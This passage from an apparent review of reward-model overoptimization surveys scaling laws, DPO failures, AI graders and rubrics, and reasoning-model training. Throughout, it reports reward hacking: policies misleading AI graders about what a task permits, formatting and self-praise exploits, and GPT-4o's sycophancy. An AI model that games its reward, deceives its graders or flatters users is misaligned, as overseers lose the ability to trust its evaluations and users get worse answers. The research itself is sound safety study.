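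The horizontal axis of the best-of-n curve also needs a small correction. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression Gao and colleagues used for KL divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound. If no output has a probability above one in 100 million, the expression overstates the divergence by at most 0.04 nats at n = 1,400. But for prompts with a few likely short answers, it keeps growing with n long after the policy has stopped changing.

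KL divergence is also a poor way to compare the two methods. In Gao and colleagues' runs, reinforcement learning had a far larger divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and also for the same amount of overoptimization. Best-of-n's divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, while reinforcement learning's grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in gold reward.

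### Larger reward models and more comparisons

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, larger reward models withstood more optimization. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. Gao and colleagues interpreted this decline as a steady gain in robustness to unfamiliar outputs. The trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold reward from the reward model's size. A KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold reward at a given KL divergence. With a larger policy, the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

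More data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. With more, they all improved, the larger ones generally faster. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 lowered it to 0.655.

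Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and training data. They found weak evidence for this. If it held generally, a developer could use the held-out loss to estimate how much optimization is safe. But it could hold only for reward models with similar kinds of errors, since a rare flaw barely changes the loss.

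Reward models improve slowly with more data and larger size, even on the ordinary test of predicting human comparisons. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. They asked how much gold reward a policy can gain if its reward model learned from M comparisons and its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K). More precisely,

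gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the probability that a given response is a suitable candidate for a given prompt.

The proof combines two limits, one of which comes from the divergence. If gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy that moves K nats from a starting policy that doesn't depend on reward can raise its average gold reward by at most σ√(2K), even if the rewards are known exactly. In standard deviations plotted against √K, this bound has the same slope of 1.41 as before.

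The data impose the other limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. In the model, the rewards of different responses are independent, so the data contain no information about responses outside the comparisons, and choosing one of these earns only the average reward. The best a policy can do is pick the highest-reward response that appears in the data and suits the prompt. At most about 2pM responses meet both conditions, and the largest of N independent normal draws grows only as √(2 ln N).

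Aouad and colleagues also showed that, for large M and K, a policy can achieve a gain within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking, from which the policy chooses the top-ranked suitable response. If the labels are noisy, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win gives the same growth rate.

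The law implies that the KL budget K should grow with log M. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one only adds a risk of overoptimization. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the largest useful budget is about 13 nats.

The simplified law also implies that more data raises the ceiling very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log M by 1.40, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Raising it another 40% would take about 60 billion comparisons. These figures are calculated from the simplified law, not measured. Under the full bound, which depends on p, the same 500-fold increase raises the ceiling by 84% if only 1% of responses suit a given prompt.

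To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site and formed 300 pairs per prompt. Smaller datasets used fewer prompts, and the smallest had 600 comparisons from two prompts. They ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy.

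For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in log M accounted for 99.0%, one in √M for 80% and a straight line in M for 57%. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against linear growth with the amount of data than it is for √log M in particular. When about a third of the preference labels were randomly reversed, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. With clean labels, √log M fitted the two larger proxies better, by a statistically significant margin. Because of the added constant a, the measured peaks need not have risen by 40%.

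The fit is surprising because the proof excludes generalization to new responses, which is the purpose of a reward model. Every response in the test was new, so the theory, taken literally, implies that the comparisons should have been useless. The proxies improved because they generalized. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for how well preference data carry over between prompts, but the proof doesn't explain why generalization should produce the same curve. The result is therefore better evidence for an empirical regularity than for the mechanism. The theorem also covers only comparisons whose pairs were chosen in advance, so it doesn't apply when a developer collects new comparisons on the optimized policy's outputs.

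### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) never trains a reward model, so one might hope it avoids the problem. The exponential rule for the best policy under a KL penalty can be inverted to give an implicit reward for any policy, equal to τ times the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one. DPO puts this reward into the usual loss for comparisons and trains the policy directly on the preference data, without generating outputs for a reward model to score.

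In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found overoptimization with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty. Their gold judgment was each policy's win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most policies peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

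Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The data support a rise followed by a fall, but they aren't enough to distinguish between the two formulas.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss that many different policies can minimize. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C, all equally likely at the start. One annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that produces A and B 50% of the time each reaches this minimum, but so does one that produces A and B 1% of the time each and C 98% of the time, even though no annotator judged C.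 Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible replies, so many such policies exist. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were absent from the data.

The usual training statistics did not help find the peak. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward had little relation to the win rate. For IPO, accuracy and win rate both rose with model size, but they had no clear relation among models of the same size.

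### What a synthetic gold reward cannot show

All these laws describe how a proxy reward model's scores diverge from a gold reward model's. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate human preferences that are too complex for the proxy to capture. This setup reproduces the proxy's limited capacity but leaves out errors in the gold judgment.

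One of Gao and colleagues' samples shows how gold scores can differ from human judgment. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10, using a proxy with 12 million parameters, chose the correct answer, a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The pothole answer is therefore the best of the three by the experiment's standard, though a person who knew the riddle would disagree.

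Gao and colleagues regard this as the main limitation of their work. People, too, sometimes prefer outputs that only appear to match what they want, as the evaluators of the robot hand did, and an experiment that defines the gold score as the truth cannot detect this. The researchers also warn that errors may be correlated between reward models. If the proxy and the gold model are built in similar ways, both may overrate the same output, and the experiment then counts the shared mistake as an improvement. Synthetic curves could therefore make a fixed reward model look safer than it is.

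In one run from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy's rating from the AI grader used to train it rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its synthetic gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The paper describes this as a divergence between the proxy grader and a reference, and explicitly does not infer that people would have found the outputs worse.

### Experiments with human judges

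Human judgments confirm the basic pattern. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained and evaluated policies on crowdworkers' preferences among replies to general instructions. As reinforcement learning, best-of-n and a related method raised the proxy reward, the policies' win rates against an OpenAI model rose and then fell. The starting policy won 44% of human comparisons. Best-of-16 and best-of-1,024 both won 51%, although best-of-1,024 used 64 times as many samples and had about 4 more nats of KL divergence.

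Dubois and colleagues then repeated the experiment with simulated annotators and found that the outcome depended on how consistent the annotators were. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the training labels and the final judgments, there was no overoptimization, and best-of-1,024 appeared much better than reinforcement learning, although human judges had ranked reinforcement learning higher. Overoptimization returned when the researchers used 13 different simulated annotators and randomly reversed a quarter of the training labels. The single GPT-4 prompt was therefore not a safe substitute for human annotators, even though it had agreed with people at least as often as they agreed with one another.

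They suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which then fails sooner. Gao and colleagues found overoptimization even with perfectly consistent labels, so noise cannot be the whole explanation. Their proxies were smaller than the gold model, and they continued to a much higher n. Noise probably makes the peak occur at a lower n, and an experiment with clean labels that stops at n = 1,024 may not reach it.

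*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared stages of a single training run. Human evaluators found that ordinary reinforcement learning had improved the policy after 79 steps. By step 158 its quality had dropped severely, although the proxy reward had risen throughout.

Human win rates have biases too. The crowdworkers in the AlpacaFarm experiments tended to prefer longer replies, and best-of-16 raised the average length from 278 characters to 570, so some of the measured improvement may come from length alone. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization experiments, controlling for length lowered the preference for their trained policies by about 5 percentage points, but their larger model's summaries were still preferred to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

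None of these experiments fits α and β to human judgments. Choi and colleagues come closest. Their law for small amounts of optimization has the same form as the best-of-n formula, with one term in the square root of KL divergence and one in the divergence itself. They estimate both coefficients before any optimization, using items that several people have rated, and then predict how much human-rated quality will improve when high-scoring items receive more weight. On a set of rated summaries, their predictions at 0.10 nats were off by an average of about 8% of the actual gain, compared with 14% with the square-root term alone.

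Choi and colleagues did not train policies on these human ratings. In a separate test, they trained a language model with DPO and used a second reward model as the gold judgment. The trained model achieved only about half the gain that ideal reweighting would have given at the same divergence. They also checked the forecasts mainly up to 0.10 nats, which is a very short stretch of the curve, since choosing the better of two samples already moves a policy by about 0.19 nats.

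## AI graders and rubrics as the source of reward

AI graders are a natural alternative when preference-trained reward models fail under optimization, because they start from capable language models, follow written instructions, and in some cases reason before grading. But a policy trained against an AI grader is still optimized to raise a learned score. Experiments have found the same rise and fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured for reward models, as well as cases where the policy's outputs misled the stronger grader that was supposed to catch the problem.

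### From a verdict to a reward

Suppose developers instruct an AI grader to score a response from 0 to 9. A grader without step-by-step reasoning gives the score immediately. Since a language model assigns a probability to every next token, developers can average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the grader puts 60% on a score of 7 and 40% on 8, the reward is 7.4. A reasoning grader first writes an analysis and then bases its score on it. This takes a lot of compute, because the grader must analyze every response the policy generates in training. A pairwise grader compares two responses at a time, and a response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins against other responses to the same prompt.

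Most of the experiments below train the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, often 8 or 16. Before updating the policy, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every response in the group earns the same reward, those rewards don't change the policy.

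With a rubric, the grader gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add the verdicts up as follows:

reward = (sum of w × g over desirable criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over undesirable criteria) / sum of |w| over all criteria.

Here w is a criterion's weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something undesirable, and g is 1 if the grader decides the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller gives 5 points for stating the maximum dose, 3 for advising when to see a doctor and −2 for inventing a side effect. A response that states the dose but also invents a side effect scores 5/10, or 0.5. Without the invented side effect, it would score 7/10, or 0.7.

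*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the weight of each undesirable criterion that the response meets and divides by the total weight of the desirable criteria only, which gives 3/8 and 5/8 for the same two responses. For any one prompt, the two formulas differ only by a fixed shift and rescaling. GRPO removes both when it standardizes the rewards, so the choice of formula doesn't affect training. Developers can also let the grader combine the criteria itself, but *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes the final score harder to trace to particular criteria.

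### Graders that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning makes an AI grader safer to optimize against. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger model stood in for human judgment. This gold grader, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses, and the researchers used the scores to train smaller Qwen3 graders.

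The graders without reasoning had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to predict the gold score directly. The reasoning graders had up to 8 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate the gold grader's written reasoning and scores, and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores. The researchers used the graders to train three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. Throughout this process, both the training grader and the gold grader scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

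The graders without reasoning produced classic overoptimization. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the grader that trained them, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. Larger graders delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter grader did not prevent it. The researchers also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with that grader and the Llama policy, and none of them prevented the collapse.

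Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning graders learned to write responses that misled the gold grader too. The researchers discovered this by reading the responses, because the gold scores had kept rising along with the training rewards, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader no longer did what users asked. Its responses contained text that misled a grader about what the task permitted and how good the response was. All of the more than 100 responses the researchers inspected used this strategy. The grading instructions already warned about responses written to manipulate the score, and the gold grader was still misled after the researchers added warnings aimed at this strategy.

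The strategy also worked on a grader that was not used in training. In the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, a model, here GPT-4.1, compares each response with one from a baseline system. On the creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. On the harder technical prompts, it scored only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained against a pairwise reasoning grader, used a related strategy and scored 90.8% on the creative-writing prompts and 86.2% on the technical ones. The Qwen policies trained against reasoning graders did not reach this level, which the researchers attribute to differences between the base models.

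The gold reward did not fall, so these runs showed no overoptimization in the usual sense. The proxy and gold rewards rose together because both graders made the same mistake, a risk that Gao and colleagues had warned about. The reasoning graders may have picked up the weakness by imitating the gold grader's reasoning. Graders that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone led to the usual rise and fall in gold reward. But imitation cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 was a different model with different instructions and a different judgment format.

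### Agreement on a test set and success in training

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each grader agreed with the gold grader on 738 held-out examples. The table gives this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Grader | Agreement with gold grader | Policies' gold score during training |
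|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated gold reasoning first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated gold reasoning first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 14-billion-parameter grader without reasoning agreed with the gold grader more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader did, but training with the smaller grader gave better results. Rubrics written by the gold grader improved agreement but did not prevent the collapse.

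The test examples came from the same collection as the graders' training data, as is usual in tests of reward models, and none came from a policy trained against these graders. Adding deceptive responses to the test might not have helped, because the gold grader supplied the correct answers and might also have given those responses a 9.

Static accuracy can still be informative when it is measured against an independent answer key. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school mathematics problems, using eight graders that saw each solution but not the correct answer. A grader's starting accuracy was the probability that it scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Across 12 pairings of policy and grader, the more accurate graders tended to accept fewer additional wrong answers, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The 95% interval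 ran from −0.94 to −0.14, so the relationship could be strong or weak.

No pairing of grader and policy raised average accuracy on new mathematics problems by more than 4 percentage points at any checkpoint, whereas rewarding correct answers directly raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points. In the worst case, a grader with 1 billion parameters went from accepting 62% of the smaller policy's answers to accepting nearly all of them, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. The graders' starting accuracy did not explain some differences between model families. When two graders with starting accuracies of about 0.70 were each used to train the same policy, one ended up accepting 99% of the policy's wrong answers and the other 91%.

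A reward must also distinguish between responses in the same group, which an accuracy score may not measure. Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion. With gpt-oss-20b as the grader, ratings were less accurate in all four settings, but training on them produced a better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produced fewer ties, so more groups provided a training signal for GRPO. Most of the differences were small, and a larger model from the same family as the grader judged the final policies.

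Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the grader wrote its critique or its verdict first. Giving the verdict first produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, with the clearest advantage for the weaker grader. They suggest that an inaccurate critique can make a weak grader's verdict less accurate. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' results, because Liu's reasoning graders had been trained to reason like a much stronger model. In Liu's experiments, a Qwen3-4B reasoning grader without that training improved policies only slightly.

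Larger graders are not always better sources of reward. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a 1.7-billion-parameter probe, which reads a verdict from a model's internal activations, trained a better policy than a larger grader that wrote its verdicts. Larger probes tended to give nearly every response a similar, extreme score. *QUBRIC* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter grader was competitive with a 235-billion-parameter one and with a leading proprietary model. The proprietary model rewarded longer responses.

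### Errors in applying a rubric

A rubric replaces one broad judgment with many narrow ones, which a grader might be expected to get right more often. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked these narrow judgments while training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. One pair of runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong grader, gpt-oss-120b.

A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same responses but did not influence training. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92.1% of both. In a separate comparison, the panel's members matched medical and science experts' labels about as well as human graders typically match one another's.

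Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. For example, if the new credits total 40 in weight and the panel unanimously rejects credits totaling 26, the rate is 65%. Requiring unanimity makes this measure conservative.

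| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, the panel judged about two thirds of the medical policy's new credits from the weak grader to be wrong. This rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting more errors in total, because once real improvement slows, the same number of wrong credits makes up a larger share of the new ones. But the policy also got worse on other measurements. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

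The strong grader used by Mahmoud and colleagues is the same model that Liu and colleagues used as their gold grader, which their policies learned to deceive. Those policies made rapid progress only after 700 steps or more, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues stopped before step 500. Steps in the two studies are not directly comparable, but an exploitation rate that stays flat for a few hundred steps could still rise sharply later.

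The researchers repeated the medical runs against the weak grader with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but at all three sizes the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Over this range, size had no noticeable effect on how often the policy collected undeserved credit. Each configuration had only one training run.

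An AI model sorted 53,447 wrong credits by the kind of error the grader had made:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. For example, a criterion might ask for a recommendation and two reasons, and the response gave one.
- In 34.6%, the grader credited something that the response implied or left out as if it were stated.
- In 29.4%, the grader accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

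The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same and changed little during training. A stronger grader seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often, so a developer might be able to target them by splitting compound criteria and requiring quotations from the response.

### Detecting the peak without a reference panel

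Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. The policy first writes responses with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable those responses are with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [ln P(response, given the question) − ln P(response, given the question and rubric)], per token.

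The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy's responses without the rubric become more like its responses with it. If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's best score. The weak grader's own reward was still rising at or near the end of training, so it could not be used to detect that peak. In the medical runs at three sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest gave a panel score within 0.13% of its peak.

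This is useful evidence for the limited-optimization version of the assumption. It helps that the untrained model could already satisfy the rubrics when shown them. The panel gave its responses 0.75 when the model could see the medical rubrics and 0.25 when it could not, and no trained policy scored as high without seeing them. The measure may be less reliable where the model cannot write a good response even when shown the rubric. It also uses the rubric as its standard, so it cannot detect a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

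### What a rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues found that this second problem remained even with the strong grader. They asked the three panel models to compare the trained medical policy with the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

When the panel graded without rubrics, it rated the trained policy's responses 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The responses had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and contained more incorrect claims. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style. Less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted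 content, which are harder to list in full than the things a good answer should mention.

The instructions for the rubric-free comparison may account for part of this reversal. The models were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response, which penalizes what the rubrics encouraged. Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask people which responses they preferred. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding problems. The trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points there. This is consistent with one-sided rubrics causing the reversal, although the researchers did not test that explanation by changing the weights.

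In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found overoptimization in a similar setup and tested a simple countermeasure. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then tested the model on prompts from other benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold grader. In medicine, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. In science, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

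Their countermeasure is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All responses in a group are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable, but a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns reward every time. Late in training, this raised the gold score by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Peak scores barely changed, and scores still fell after the peak. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy lost 16 to 18 points from its peak instead of 21.5. Dropping criteria would therefore mainly help developers who train past the peak.

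### How a policy finds a grader's bias

Exploitation can begin abruptly. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case found by accident among 16 training runs. A Qwen3-4B policy was learning to answer factual questions, and GPT-4o compared each response with a reference answer. Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Then the policy's judged accuracy on questions it had not trained on jumped from about 5% to 95%.

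The policy learned to format its responses differently but did not become more accurate. It added headings, bullet points, bold text and sections of supposed context. At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses to a fixed sample of 150 questions correct, but only 6.7% of all the responses contained the reference answer, down from 8.0% before training. About 85% of the responses marked correct did not contain the reference answer. Grading the responses five times gave nearly identical results, which rules out random variation in the grader as the explanation.

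To isolate the effect of format, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to other models' responses while keeping their answers the same. This raised their judged accuracy by 7 to 13 points. The same formatting did not consistently help the policy that had already developed its own format, and it lowered that policy's score on one of the two question sets. The grader was given the correct answer each time, so a known answer does not make a reward verifiable if a language model still decides whether the response matches it.

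Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and did not see the problem again in many further runs. This is only limited evidence that the new prompt fixed it, because 15 of the original 16 runs had not shown the problem either. If such an exploit appears in one run in 16, there is about a 27% chance that it would not appear in any of 20 further runs.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL to study when such exploits appear. One AI grader scores a response by its rubric, and a second checks for a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for the response itself. The policy's reward is

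rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not).

Because the two parts are recorded separately, the researchers can see when the policy starts to increase the bonus at the expense of the task. They tested four features on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for medical questions, with a Qwen3-4B policy. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. The earliest exploitation began at step 68, with stock phrases of goodwill in medical answers, and the latest at step 478, with self-praise in the instruction-following task.

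The policy found features sooner when they already tended to appear in good responses. Over the first 60 steps, the goodwill phrases were about equally common in successful and unsuccessful responses, with an odds ratio of 1.02. Self-praise was much less common in successful ones, with an odds ratio of 0.53, so training on the rubric initially discouraged it. A harmless-looking feature that accompanies good responses may therefore be the first thing a policy learns to overuse. The evidence is six runs with one small model, but the order was the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus in some of the runs.

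Exploits also spread faster when the policy could produce them more easily. Most features became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps of the onset. A strict output format spread more slowly. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B could produce that format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The exploits reduced performance on the task itself. Training on medical questions without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. Exploitation is easier to see in this testbed than in practice, because a real grader's biases are numerous, unlabeled and mixed in with its judgment of quality.

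### Using fixed checks for parts of a rubric

One way to reduce these errors is to leave the AI grader fewer decisions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images with a method called RLR³. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as the time shown on a clock, a language model only extracts the value from the response, and a fixed program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model does not see the correct value, so it cannot copy it by mistake. For criteria that require interpretation, an AI grader compares the response with a reference text. Neither model sees the image, because a model that did might work out the answer itself and credit the response with it. If a response fails an essential criterion, its reward is zero, however well it does on the others.

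The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a vision-language model, on three datasets and compared RLR³ with a verifiable reward based only on the final answer. They averaged scores over 15 benchmarks, and the model's average before training was 73.5.

| Training data | Final-answer reward | RLR³ |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The best result was 4.7 points above the original model, and RLR³ usually improved for longer before leveling off. Yu and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report from each run by its score on these same benchmarks, so the comparison excludes later training. They also did not train a policy on the same rubrics with an ordinary AI grader judging every criterion. The gains show that adding detailed rubrics to a final-answer reward can help, but not how much of the improvement came from making the rubrics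 harder to exploit.

A separate audit of the grader tested this more directly. The researchers wrote 1,000 bad responses, including some designed to trick the grader. With the full method, the grader wrongly credited 18.0% of the criteria it checked on the adversarial responses. This rate rose to 21.2% without the fixed checks and to 22.4% when the grader could see the correct values and the image. On ordinary responses, accuracy was about 95% in every version, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown that the full method was safer.

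## Reward hacking in the training of reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them with far more reinforcement learning than most of the experiments described so far used, mainly on mathematics and programming, where a fixed check can supply the reward.

Reward hacking can exploit a flaw in a learned reward model, a coded test or the environment, meaning the files, tools and networks the policy can reach. If a program passes its unit tests but doesn't work, the tests were too narrow. If the policy copies a published answer, the tests may be fine, but the environment gave it access to the answer. Neither failure involves a learned judgment, so neither is direct evidence about whether learned reward models stay accurate. They do show how readily policies find errors in a reward during large training runs, and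 what else a policy learns when it is rewarded for exploiting one.

### DeepSeek's rules and reward models

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1*, first describes R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Rules rewarded mathematics answers that matched the known ones, programs that passed test cases, and responses in the right format. Accuracy on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

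DeepSeek left out neural reward models, both for final answers and for individual steps of reasoning. It said that the policy may hack such a model in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining the model takes extra computing power and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek cited Gao and colleagues' experiments on the risk of hacking and gave no measurements of its own. Its objection to retraining implies that retraining is a possible remedy, but DeepSeek saw no need for it where rules were available.

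The decision covered only tasks with checkable answers. R1 also had to be helpful and harmless, and DeepSeek did train reward models for those goals. According to a longer version of the report, published in *Nature* in September 2025, the last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek added preference-based rewards only for the final 400 because it had found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. In one experiment, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy got worse at competitive programming. The helpfulness model was not meant to predict programming skill, so this shows damage to the policy without proving that the helpfulness scores were wrong.

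DeepSeek has since relied more on learned rewards. For V3.2, released in December 2025, it kept rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks but scored general tasks with an AI grader that used a separate rubric for each prompt. DeepSeekMath-V2 writes mathematical proofs, which cannot be judged by the final answer alone, so DeepSeek trained a grader to find errors in proofs and kept improving it as the prover improved. DeepSeek has therefore limited the optimization or updated the grader rather than relying on a fixed reward model through a long run.

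### Flattery in GPT-4o

Stopping early requires some sign that training has gone too far. When OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update that it later withdrew, none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a May 2025 postmortem, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. Together, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

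The reward model fitted to users' ratings may have predicted those ratings accurately. But OpenAI acknowledged that such ratings can favor agreeable replies, so even a model that predicted them perfectly would have rewarded flattery. As with the robot hand, more judgments of the same kind would have reinforced the error. The case therefore counts against the updated-model version of the assumption when the new judgments share the old ones' flaw.

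### How a persona reward spread goblins

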